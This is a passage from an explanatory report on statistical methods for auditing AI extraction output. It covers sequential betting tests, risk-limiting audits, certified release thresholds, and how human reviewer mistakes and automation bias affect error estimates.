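The largest stake reproduces the zero-error plan of 59 documents, but a single error reduces the auditor's wealth to zero. A stake of 0.842 requires 14 more clean documents but leaves the auditor with some wealth after an error. It also reproduces the inverse of Wald's likelihood ratio for 1% against 5%. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), when the auditor bets against a single rate with one particular alternative in mind, the likelihood ratio makes the logarithm of wealth grow fastest on average.

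### Intervals that hold at every look

An office that wants to know the error rate, and not just whether it is below 5%, can run a separate bet against every possible rate. It permanently discards a rate once the bet against it reaches 1/α. The rates remaining at any moment form an interval, and the series of intervals is called a confidence sequence. With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only for one sample size fixed in advance.

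A confidence sequence lets the agency check the results after every document and extend the sample whenever the interval is too wide to act on, but its interval is wider than the exact interval for a fixed sample size. For five errors in 500 documents, the exact interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. A confidence sequence that puts weight on a range of error rates averaging 2% gives 0.2% to 2.9% for the same sample, which is about a third wider.

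The agency should also report this interval instead of the raw error rate after any sequential test. If Wald's test accepts a batch after 55 error-free documents, the observed error rate is 0%, but the test stopped at that point because no errors had been found.

For a finite batch, the fair bet changes as reviewers remove documents. If a batch of N documents has an error rate of m, and i − 1 inspections have found k errors, the error rate among the remaining documents is (Nm − k)/(N − i + 1). The auditor bets against this figure instead of m. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) used this method to audit elections.

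### Election audits that limit risk

Election officials already use sequential sampling to check large volumes of machine output. Scanners read paper ballots and report a winner. In a risk-limiting audit, people examine randomly chosen ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance that the audit confirms the result anyway is at most the risk limit, such as 5%.

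Waudby-Smith and colleagues score a ballot for the reported winner as 1, a ballot for the loser as 0 and any other ballot as ½. The reported winner won if the average over all ballots exceeds ½. The auditor bets against an average of ½ or less, and confirms the result when the lower end of the confidence sequence exceeds ½. With several losing candidates, the audit compares the winner with each of them and stops when all the comparisons succeed. It needs no correction for multiple tests, because a false result is confirmed only if the comparison with the true winner wrongly succeeds.

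In a simulated audit of the 2019 Canadian election, the method confirmed the Liberal candidate's win in the district of Waterloo after about 160 ballots. The candidate had received 31,085 of 63,708 votes. The agency could likewise stop early when its error rate is well below the limit it has promised. If the rate is close to the limit, the audit may continue until reviewers have checked most of the batch.

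An election audit can use the machine's vote totals without assuming they are correct. One of the betting strategies in *RiLACS* sets the stake from the reported totals. In simulations, small errors in those totals hardly changed the number of ballots needed, while larger ones sometimes raised it considerably. Neither affected the risk limit. An office could likewise use confidence scores to set its stakes. Inaccurate scores would require extra inspections but would not make a false acceptance more likely.

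The sample size also depends on the type of audit. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) distinguishes audits that only read the sampled ballots from comparison audits, which check each sampled ballot against the machine's record of it. When the winning margin halves, the first kind needs about four times as many ballots, while a comparison audit needs only twice as many. At a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit, a comparison audit takes about 1,200 ballots. Checking each AI output against its source document is also a comparison audit, so an office that uses AI output to compute a total should keep the record for each document as well as the total.

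All these audits depend on a ballot manifest, a correct count of the ballots in each storage batch. Errors in the manifest about as large as the winning margin can invalidate the risk limit, but counting every ballot by hand to create one can take longer than the audit. Fuller and colleagues propose a faster method in which officials first weigh or measure the stacks to get a rough count they can trust, and check the scanner's count against it. They then count a random sample of batches by hand. For California at a 3% margin, Fuller and colleagues estimate that this would shorten a comparison audit by a factor of about 438.

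They also propose drawing a physical ballot at random, reading the identifier printed on it and looking up its record, which avoids searching a box for one particular ballot. But if several ballots share one identifier, they all lead to the same record, and other records may match no ballot. Auditors who start from paper would never see those phantom records, so the method includes a separate test for duplicates. An office that starts from source documents to find omissions needs a similar check for extracted records that match no document.

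*Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic, 2026) describes how to confirm that a party truly won a majority without confirming every seat it reportedly won. Suppose a party reportedly won five seats and needs three to form a government. If it really won fewer than three, at least three of the five results are false. The auditor runs a bet for each seat and multiplies the three smallest wealths. If the product reaches 1/α, the auditor confirms the majority.

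This also lets auditors shift their effort between seats as results come in, concentrating on those with the weakest evidence and avoiding those the party probably lost. In simulations, some based on India's 2014 election, confirming only the party's majority took up to almost a thousand times fewer ballots than confirming every reported win. An office could use the same reasoning to show that at least 20 of 28 types of field meet a standard, if it can tolerate failures in the other eight, but it could not use the result to vouch for any particular type.

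### Financial audits with unreliable predictions

Errors in financial records differ in size, and an auditor may have an AI system that predicts which records are wrong. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends the betting method to this case. The aim is to estimate the share of all reported money that is misstated, and to stop sampling once the confidence sequence is narrow enough, for example five percentage points wide.

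Let π_i be transaction i's share of the total money, f_i the fraction of its value that is misstated, and q_i the probability of selecting it at the current step. The auditor checks the selected transaction and computes f_i · π_i / q_i. On average, this equals the share of the total money that is misstated in the transactions not yet checked before this step, so the auditor can bet on it with any selection probabilities, even ones that change after each check.

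The best choice would make q_i proportional to π_i · f_i, because every draw would then give exactly the same value. But the auditor doesn't know f_i before checking. Shekhar and colleagues compare two ways of using a prediction S_i in its place:

- If the auditor knows that every prediction is accurate to within a stated percentage, the selection probabilities can be proportional to π_i · S_i.
- Without such a guarantee, the auditor selects in proportion to money alone and uses the predictions only to adjust the result of each draw.

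Without the guarantee, a confident but wrong prediction could give a selected transaction an enormous value, as in Koomullil's grant audits. The auditor would then have to keep all stakes very small to avoid negative wealth, so the interval would narrow slowly.

The second method adds a correction, β · (S_i − S̄), to each draw, where S̄ is the expected value of the prediction S_i for that draw. The correction averages zero, so it introduces no bias. The auditor learns β from earlier checks. If the predictions have followed the misstatements closely, β becomes large enough to cancel much of the variation between draws, but if they have been useless, β stays near zero and they have little effect.

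In simulations, sampling by money reached the target width after far fewer checks than sampling all transactions equally, especially when a few transactions held most of the money. Using predictions to select transactions reduced the number of checks further when all predictions were within 10% of the truth. For the second method, the simulated predictions were true values mixed with varying proportions of random noise. This method greatly reduced the number of checks when the predictions were mostly accurate, but the reduction shrank as the noise increased.

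A further test used house sales in King County, Washington, with the sale prices as the reported amounts. Sampling by money again needed far fewer checks than equal sampling. Adjusting for the predictions helped more when their correlation with the misstatements was 0.82 than when it was 0.71. However, the misstatements were artificial. One machine-learning model generated most of them from the features of the houses and a similar model predicted them, so real accounting errors may be harder to predict. The tests also involved only 200 to 250 transactions at a time, so they don't show how much an office with 90,000 documents would save.

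The method's coverage guarantee is more certain than its savings, because the guarantee is a theorem that holds regardless of how good the predictions are. An office with an untested error predictor could therefore use the correction to find out whether the predictor is useful. Reviewers can also work through small groups of documents between updates, which makes the method practical for a team.

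### Letting the auditor choose the cases

To find failures, people who test AI systems often try a few cases, notice a weakness, and try more of the same kind. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* examines what an auditor can prove from such a search if they decide along the way which case to try next and when to stop.

It cannot establish the system's average error rate, because no weighting can correct for cases chosen without known selection probabilities.

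The search can, however, show that a weak spot exists. The auditor first sets a minimum accuracy and a minimum group size, such as 5% of all inputs, then tests the hypothesis that every group of at least that size meets the standard. At each step, the auditor picks a group, draws a case from it at random and bets that the answer will be wrong. If the hypothesis is true, no way of picking groups can make the bets profitable on average, so reaching £20 is strong evidence against it. The auditor doesn't have to identify the failing group exactly.

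Passing the system is harder. The paper tests a second hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will settle on failing groups within a set number of cases, m. It proves that no valid test can reject this hypothesis before the m-th case with a probability above its false-positive risk, because the search might still succeed. Even after the m-th case, a pass applies only to this auditor's strategy. Concluding that the whole system is sound also requires that the strategy would eventually find any failing group that exists, and that m is large enough.

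A pass can be misleading, as an experiment with 448 science questions shows. The simulated system was weak in chemistry, and the required accuracy was 85%. An adaptive auditor, which retrained a small model after each answer to predict where the next errors would be, detected the weakness more often than auditors with fixed sampling strategies. The fixed strategies often passed the flawed system. Those passes were valid results about the searches, but publishing them as certificates would be dangerous. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 questions.

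The researchers then audited the system that extracts social information from clinical notes. They set the required accuracy at 83%, slightly below the overall agreement of 88%, and 11 of the 28 categories fell short. The adaptive auditor was not given the accuracy of any category, yet it came to sample the weak ones more often (correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and its sampling frequency). No single category could count as a failing group, though, because each made up only 3.6% of the comparisons and the minimum was 5%. An office that cares about individual fields should therefore set the minimum group size below the share of its smallest important field.

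The proof also requires the auditor to draw documents at random from the chosen group. If the auditor writes test documents or asks a model to generate them, a failure shows only that the system does badly on documents like those, which may be rare in practice. The agency could spend part of its repair budget searching for weak spots, and make any suspected group its own stratum in the next month's random sample.

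## Setting a threshold for release without review

Machine-learning researchers use the term selective prediction for releasing high-confidence outputs and sending the rest to people for review. The office has to choose the release threshold, the score above which nobody checks an output. If reviewers label a random sample of outputs right or wrong, the office can use those labels to set a threshold that guarantees a maximum error rate, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

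### The curve of error against coverage

Suppose the agency draws 667 of the month's 100,000 documents at random, before any other review, and labels them all. Sorting them by score shows what each threshold would have done:

| Threshold | Documents at or above it | Coverage | Errors among them | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 300 | 45% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9995 | 400 | 60% | 1 | 0.25% |
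| 0.999 | 500 | 75% | 3 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 600 | 90% | 6 | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 630 | 94% | 10 | 1.6% |
| 0 | 667 | 100% | 19 | 2.8% |

Coverage is the share of outputs above the threshold. Plotting the error rate against coverage gives the error-coverage curve, or risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve is a common summary and equals the average error rate over all levels of coverage.

If the agency wants at most 2% errors, it needs an upper bound on the error rate that allows for both chance in the sample and the way it chose the threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, ten of the 630 documents (1.6%) were wrong. A true rate above 2% could easily produce that few errors, and if the agency chose 0.90, it would be doing so partly because this result looked good.

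### Certifying one threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use an exact binomial bound. If n labelled outputs lie above a fixed threshold and k of them are wrong, the upper bound b on the true error rate is the solution of:

Σ C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

Here δ is the risk that the bound is too low, for example 5%. The bound is the upper end of a Clopper-Pearson interval that puts all of this risk on one side, so it is slightly lower than the upper end of the two-sided interval.

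For six errors in 600, the bound is 1.96%, so the agency can certify the threshold of 0.99 for a target of 2%. Five errors in 500 give the same observed rate but a bound of 2.09%, which is too high. As in stratified sampling, the confidence scores only sort the documents, so the bound is valid even if the scores are useless, although the agency would then have to send many good outputs to review for no benefit.

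Certifying a single threshold is the same as running an acceptance test on a sample of 600 released documents and allowing up to six errors. If the true error rate is 1%, the agency would certify the threshold only 61% of the time. With a sample of 1,500 and up to 20 errors allowed, it would certify the same threshold 92% of the time.

### Choosing among several thresholds

The bound assumes that the office fixed the threshold before seeing the labels. If it tries ten and keeps the one with the highest coverage that passes, it has ten chances to be fooled. The Bonferroni correction divides the risk by the number of candidates, so each of the ten bounds has a risk of 0.5%. Here are the bounds for the agency's five strictest candidates:

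| Threshold | Errors | Bound if fixed in advance | Bound if one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0 in 300 | 0.99% | 1.75% |
| 0.9995 | 1 in 400 | 1.18% | 1.84% |
| 0.999 | 3 in 500 | 1.54% | 2.18% |
| 0.99 | 6 in 600 | 1.96% | 2.59% |
| 0.90 | 10 in 630 | 2.68% | 3.37% |

After the correction, the lowest threshold that meets the 2% target is 0.9995, and coverage drops from 90% to 60%. The agency could have certified a threshold of 0.99 only if the 600 documents had contained no more than three errors.

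Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the number of candidate thresholds with a binary search. It starts in the middle of the sorted sample, then tries a lower threshold after a pass and a higher one after a failure. For the agency's 667 documents, the search takes ten steps, each with a tenth of the total risk. The proof treats each threshold as fixed, which is a weakness because the search chooses thresholds after seeing earlier results. An office can avoid this problem by writing down its candidate thresholds beforehand.

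Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on photographs, with the risk set at 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten categories, their network classified 93.5% of images correctly. They certified an error rate below 1% at 79% coverage, and the error rate on fresh images was 0.92%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, certifying a 2% error rate left only 21% coverage.

In *Learn then Test* (2021), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues treat each threshold as a hypothesis to test, namely that its error rate is above the target. An office can then use any standard method for multiple tests. One of them, fixed-sequence testing, often needs no correction for the number of thresholds tested. The office orders the thresholds before seeing the labels, usually from strictest to loosest, then tests each at the full 5% risk and stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad threshold only if the first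 bad one in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

In the agency's sample, the four strictest thresholds pass and 0.90 fails. The agency can therefore release documents without review at a threshold of 0.99 and keep its coverage of 90%.

The sequence of thresholds shouldn't start too high. Ruling out a 2% error rate takes at least 149 documents without errors, so a first threshold with only 100 documents above it would fail even if all of them were correct, and the test would end there. Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds with fewer than 25 outputs above them in an image test with a target of 15%. A lower target requires a larger minimum number of outputs.

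Another option is to split the labels, choose a threshold on one part and check it once on the other. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives guarantees for both this method and Bonferroni. The two methods are about equally efficient for the agency if 1% of the documents are wrong and there are ten candidate thresholds. With Bonferroni, 12 errors in 1,200 documents give an upper bound on the error rate of just over 2%, while with a split, 6 errors in the 600 documents held out for the check give 1.96%. But whether a split produces a certificate depends on luck, and in the paper's tests 12 of 20 splits did.

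### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker guarantee. The office gives each labelled output a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a document that is both released and wrong. It then chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies:

(total loss in the sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the expected loss on the next output is then at most α, provided the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this expectation averages over the labelled sample as well as the next output. The threshold from one sample may be too low, as long as other possible samples would make up for it. Learn then Test instead gives a 95% chance that the threshold the office uses meets the target.

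The error rate among released documents may also fail to meet the condition on the loss. Raising the threshold can't increase the number of wrong documents released per 100 received, but it can increase this error rate. If a stricter threshold reduces the released documents from 600 with six errors to 100 with two, the error rate rises from 1% to 2%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) notes that the standard rule can fail arbitrarily badly in such cases.

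Angelopoulos replaces the condition with one about stability. Let K be the largest number of places the threshold would move in the ranking if one labelled output were removed. The method can then miss its target by an amount that depends on the average of K:

2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing such an excess by the coverage gives its effect on the error rate among released outputs. With the agency's 667 labels, a target of 2% and an average K of five, the excess among released outputs could be 1.6 percentage points at 90% coverage and 7.3 points at 20%. K tends to be small when the scores rank outputs well, because the error rate then crosses the target only once as the threshold falls.

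Wang and colleagues also construct an exact example in which an earlier rule misses the target. That rule picks the highest coverage at which the labelled sample appears to meet the target with a small allowance. Wang and colleagues instead certify a safe threshold on separate data, then lower it by a limited number of places, which can be very cautious. If the agency knew that a threshold with 60% coverage had a true error rate of 0.25%, their more generous certificate would let it release at most six more of the 667 sampled documents, or about one more percentage point of coverage.

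*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a simpler fix, which replaces each loss with the highest value it takes at any stricter threshold. This restores the guarantee but uses the worst case for every output. Fixed-sequence testing seems better for most offices because it is easy to explain and its guarantee applies to the threshold in use.

### How much an office has to defer

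Some targets are out of reach however good the statistical method is. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the smallest share of outputs that a system with an overall error rate of μ must defer to meet a target of α:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

This minimum assumes a perfect ranking, so that every deferred output is wrong. With an overall error rate of 2.9%, the agency would have to defer at least 1.9% of its documents to reach 1%. In one of Kotte's tests, an open 72-billion-parameter model had a 24% error rate when extracting names from news text. Reaching 10% would require deferring at least 15.6% of the texts.

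Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target error rate, with targets of up to 20%. The tasks were extracting names, answering questions, classifying text and filling in structured records. The simplest bound certified 51 combinations, and one based on the betting method certified 80, or 11%. None of them exceeded its target on the test data. The structured records had an average error rate of 3.3%, and the system could release them all without review. No combination passed on a question set with an 80% error rate.

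In cases where no single score could certify a threshold, combining several scores never did either. An office that fails to certify a useful threshold should therefore check its overall error rate first. If that rate is far above the target, a better model will probably help more than a better score.

### The gap to a perfect ranking

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but ranks every right output above every wrong one. With such a ranking, the agency could release 97.1% of its documents without an error. The selective-classification gap is the ideal system's accuracy minus the real system's at the same coverage. At 90% coverage, the agency's gap is one percentage point.

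Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

- Ambiguity in the inputs, such as a smudged digit that even the best reader could get wrong.
- The limits of the model, which may be too simple for the task.
- Ranking errors, where wrong outputs have higher scores than right ones.
- Chance variation in a finite sample.
- Practical flaws, mainly incomplete training and differences between the training data and new data.

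The sum is only an upper limit, and one change can affect several terms. For example, a stronger model often ranks its outputs better too.

To study the terms separately, Rabanser and Papernot first had models tell apart two crescent-shaped groups of artificial data points. The gap widened when they blurred the groups into each other or used a simpler model. The same happened with real images, where accuracy at a given coverage was lower on images whose labels people disagreed about, and small networks had larger gaps than big ones. The gap also grew as they corrupted test images more severely, and when a cancer detector received images from a different hospital.

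The test of recalibration used three networks on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, made the confidence scores much better calibrated but barely changed the gap. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most.

Rescaling confidence scores usually fails because it keeps the outputs in the same order, so the top 90% of documents still contain the same errors. Recalibrating Model A left its AUROC unchanged for the same reason.

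Temperature scaling is a partial exception when a model chooses among several options. For example, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of one answer with nine weak rivals from 0.93 to 0.55, but lowers that of another with one strong rival only from 0.69 to 0.60, which reverses their order. Such changes in order generally have little effect on the gap. Recalibration can even do harm if it sorts scores into a few bins and gives each bin one value, because the scores then no longer separate the safer outputs in a bin from the riskier ones.

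Reordering the outputs requires new information about each one. In *Beyond Logprobs*, for instance, checks against the scanned page ranked extracted values far better than the model's token probabilities did. An office can also train a second model to predict which outputs are wrong. If that model predicts errors in new documents better than the existing score does, the office can rank by its predictions instead.

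Developers can also train a language model to rank its own answers. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, reward right answers and penalise wrong ones, with larger rewards and penalties when the model states more confidence in an answer than in others. This training improved the error-coverage curve more than training for accuracy alone or for accuracy and calibration together, including on tasks unlike those used in training.

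A second model can also supply the new information. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend its answers to graduate-level science questions against challenges from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller model accepted 77% of the answers without revision, and 84.2% of those were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. When GPT-5.4 defended its answers against its smaller version, the smaller model accepted only 43% of them, but 97.6% of those were right. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, accepted answers from weaker pairs of models were no more accurate than rejected ones, and sometimes less accurate.

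### Why released outputs still need random checks

Like an acceptance test, a certificate limits only the average error rate, so confident errors can be concentrated in one type of document. Suppose 5% of the agency's released documents use an unusual form, and the system gets 15% of these wrong but only 0.26% of the others. The overall error rate is still 1%, so the certificate would be correct.

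The average error rate can also change when the mix of documents changes. If the unusual form grows from 5% to 15% of released documents, the overall error rate rises to about 2.5%, above the certified 2%, even though the error rate for each type of document stays the same.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions. After a moderate change in the mix of question groups, a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials. The paper's alternative sets a threshold for each group and divides the risk among the groups. On school science questions, two of the three models then stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but their coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder benchmark, one of those two models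 deferred every question, and the other still exceeded the limit slightly in its worst group.

Separate thresholds also require many more labels. If the agency wants to certify a 2% error rate for each of ten document types at a total risk of 5%, it needs at least 263 error-free documents of each type, or 2,630 in all. It may be more practical to certify the common types and send the rare ones to reviewers.

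All these guarantees assume that future outputs resemble the labelled ones. Kotte tested what happens when they don't, by setting thresholds on one dataset and applying them to another. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. This was a severe test, because the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new data. Still, a user could not have detected the failure from the certificates. A new supplier, form or model version can cause a similar failure.

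The agency should therefore keep checking a random sample of released documents for as long as it uses the threshold. Otherwise its reviewers would see only documents below the threshold, and verification bias would return. A monthly sample of 600 is only 0.7% of the 90,000 released documents. Reviewers should record the document type with each error so that they can spot a cluster of errors in one type. Together with the full review of deferred documents, these checks provide the labels the agency needs to certify a new threshold when its documents or model change.

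## Allowing for mistakes by human reviewers and AI judges

The calculations so far assume that reviewers mark every inspected output correctly. In practice, they overlook some errors and flag some correct outputs as wrong. When errors are rare, even a fairly careful reviewer can make more mistakes than there are errors in the sample.

### What reviewer mistakes do to a plan

Suppose the agency's reviewers miss 20% of the errors they inspect and wrongly flag 1% of the right outputs. Let p be the true error rate, s the share of wrong outputs that reviewers flag, and f the share of right outputs that they flag. The error rate they report is then:

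r = s · p + f · (1 − p)

For all 100,000 documents, the true error rate of 2.9% appears as 0.8 · 0.029 + 0.01 · 0.971, or 3.3%. For the released documents, a true rate of 1% appears as 1.8%, and more than half of the flagged documents are correct. Missed errors and false flags cancel out at a true rate of 4.8%. Reviewers report too many errors when the true rate is below that and too few when it is above.

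False flags affect zero-error plans most. With n = 299, reviewers have 299 chances to flag a correct document in a perfect batch, so the plan rejects such a batch 95% of the time. The plan that inspects 132 documents and allows three errors is less affected, but its chance of accepting a batch with 1% errors still drops from 96% to 79%.

If reviewers miss some errors but never flag correct outputs, bad batches are more likely to be accepted. When reviewers miss 20% of errors, the chance of accepting a batch at the rejectable rate rises from 9.9% to 22% for the plan with n = 132, and from 5% to 9% for the plan with n = 299. Inspecting 373 documents instead of 299 brings the chance back down to 5%.

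The office can reduce false flags by having a second reviewer confirm each one, which adds about three checks per 299 documents in a perfect batch. If the second reviewer has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, only 0.01% of correct documents are flagged by both. However, both reviewers also have to spot each real error, so only 64% of errors are caught. A zero-error plan for a 1% error rate then needs 460 documents, and a perfect batch passes it about 95% of the time.

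### Correcting the reported error rate

An office that knows s and f can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Choi and colleagues apply it to both human reviewers and AI judges. For the agency, (0.0329 − 0.01) / 0.79 gives the true rate of 2.9%.

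The correction makes the estimate less precise. A small change in r shifts the corrected rate by 1/(s − f) times as much. For a small change in s the factor is −p/(s − f), and for f it is −(1 − p)/(s − f). Squaring each factor and multiplying it by the variance of the quantity concerned gives the approximate total:

Var(p̂) ≈ [r(1 − r)/n + p² · s(1 − s)/m_w + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/m_r] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of audited outputs, m_w the number of known wrong outputs used to measure s, and m_r the number of known right outputs used to measure f. For a simple random sample of 1,000 documents, the agency's standard error depends on what it knows about its reviewers:

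| Knowledge of the reviewers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| They make no mistakes | 0.53 |
| s and f known exactly | 0.71 |
| Measured on 200 wrong and 2,000 right outputs | 0.77 |
| Measured on 200 wrong and 200 right outputs | 1.13 |

The false-flag rate matters most because 97% of the documents are correct. If the agency measured that rate on only 200 correct outputs, the standard error would stay above 0.87 percentage points no matter how many documents it audited.

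The formula is of little use at very low error rates. If these reviewers flagged five of 500 released documents, the reported rate would be 1%, the same as their false-flag rate, and the corrected rate would be zero. With four flags, the corrected rate would be negative. An office in this position learns more by having an expert decide whether each flag is correct.

An office that knows nothing about its reviewers' reliability cannot work out the true error rate from one review per output. A reported error rate of 3.3% could mean a true rate of 2.9% with the reviewers above, or 4.1% with reviewers who miss 20% of errors and never flag a correct output.

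### Reviewers who defer to the AI

People who check an AI's answer tend to accept it too readily, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls automation bias. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report one of the largest experiments on this, which used a task much like the agency's. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. They had prepared the figures by hand, so they controlled which ones were wrong and why.

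Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the written rules on which figures count. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction. The miss rate depends on the mix of errors, so a single rate describes reviewers poorly.

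Participants also accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer right ones when they had to type the correct value after each rejection. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75. Everyone in the experiment saw the supposed AI answer, so the results cannot separate errors caused by deference to the AI from errors caused by the difficulty of the task.

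*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions with annotators who did not. The 410 annotators labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of right labels it found, was 0.47 when the researchers treated the unassisted annotators' majority vote as correct. The score rose to 0.79 when they used labels from annotators who had seen the suggestions. The suggestions did not save time, but they made annotators more confident.

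Choosing themes takes judgement, so the effect is probably weaker when reviewers copy a number from a form, but it could be substantial for codes assigned to medical reports. Agreement between reviewers is also poor evidence that a label is correct if they all saw the same suggestion. All five annotators endorsed 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, but 38% when the software highlighted its suggestions in advance.

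Reviewers may not realize they are missing errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, because they had run generic checks or misread evidence of it.

The most direct safeguard is to hide the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied less on AI if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Kentucky's cancer registry uses a blinded review. In document extraction, a reviewer can type the value from the scan while software compares it with the AI's value. If the reviewer mistypes something, the two values differ, and a third person can choose between them without knowing which came from the AI. An AI error goes undetected only if the reviewer makes the same one. Typing takes longer than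 confirming, so the office can reserve blind review for the random sample and show reviewers the AI's answers when they do repair work.

### Missing errors because they are rare

Reviewers who rarely see an error are more likely to overlook the next one. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in baggage images. In one simulated baggage test cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when targets appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%.

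*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people could tell targets from other items about equally well whether targets were rare or common, but that they wanted different amounts of evidence before reporting one. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be too high, but the direction was consistent. In most of the experiments with rare targets, 2% to 5% of images contained one, a range that includes the agency's overall error rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in radiologists and airport security staff, so training doesn't remove it.

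It is uncertain how strongly this applies to reading documents. If it does apply, the agency's reviewers will catch a smaller share of the errors in released documents than in low-confidence ones, where errors are far more common. Suppose they catch 60% of errors in released documents and 90% in low-confidence ones, and raise no false flags. If the agency measured only the 90% rate and used it to correct for missed errors in both groups, it would report an error rate of 0.67% among released documents when the true rate is 1%.

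The agency can avoid this mismatch by shuffling both groups into one queue and hiding the confidence scores. Reviewers would also see errors more often in the agency's stratified sample than in the released documents alone.

### Double review and planted cases

Under double review, two people check each output independently and a third decides when they disagree. If all three miss 20% of errors and wrongly flag 1% of right outputs, the result is the same as a majority vote. The probability of catching an error is:

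s³ + 3s²(1 − s)

Having two people review each document and a third settle their disagreements raises the share of errors caught from 80% to 90% and cuts false flags from 1% to 0.03%. The third person sees only about 3% of the agency's documents. If that person is an expert who makes no mistakes, the share caught rises to 96%.

Extra votes help only when each reviewer catches more than half of the errors. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individual students missed 51% of those images, and majority votes of seven students missed slightly more. Majority voting would also miss more of the rule-based errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment. If each reviewer catches 31% of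 them, a majority of three independent reviewers catches only 23%. Clearer rules or a specialist would help more than extra votes.

An office can measure the catch rate s and the false-flag rate f by planting outputs with known answers among the ordinary ones. About 100 planted errors are enough to estimate an 80% catch rate to within eight percentage points. Estimating a 1% false-flag rate to within half a point takes about 2,000 correct outputs, which the office can collect from earlier double reviews. The planted errors should be copies of real ones, in realistic proportions, because reviewers who catch most wrong digits may miss most misapplied rules. The office also has to leave planted cases out of the error count.

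Planted cases can also change how reviewers behave. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app. A third of the images had known answers, and users learned after each of these whether they had been right. The share of cancerous images among the rest stayed at 20%. Raising the cancerous share of the known images from 20% to 50% reduced misses on the others but increased false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a similar result from earlier work that tried seven remedies. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

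Giving reviewers feedback on a realistic mix of cases may worsen the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in studies that gave feedback after every image, possibly because it kept confirming that targets were rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Planted cases therefore seem more dependable for measuring reviewers than for improving them. An office that uses them to keep reviewers alert should have someone confirm each flag, because false flags badly distort estimates of low error rates.

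Another remedy is to ask for a probability instead of a yes or no. Epping and colleagues averaged nine users' probabilities for each image and recalibrated the averages against the known images:

ln(c_new / (1 − c_new)) = a · ln(c / (1 − c)) + b

Here c is the average probability, and the known images determine a and b. With 20% of the known images cancerous, this recalibration cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms of about 3%. The pipeline also recalibrated each user's answers before averaging them. Without the second recalibration, that step raised individual misses from 35–40% to about 60%.

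### When an AI judge replaces the direct audit

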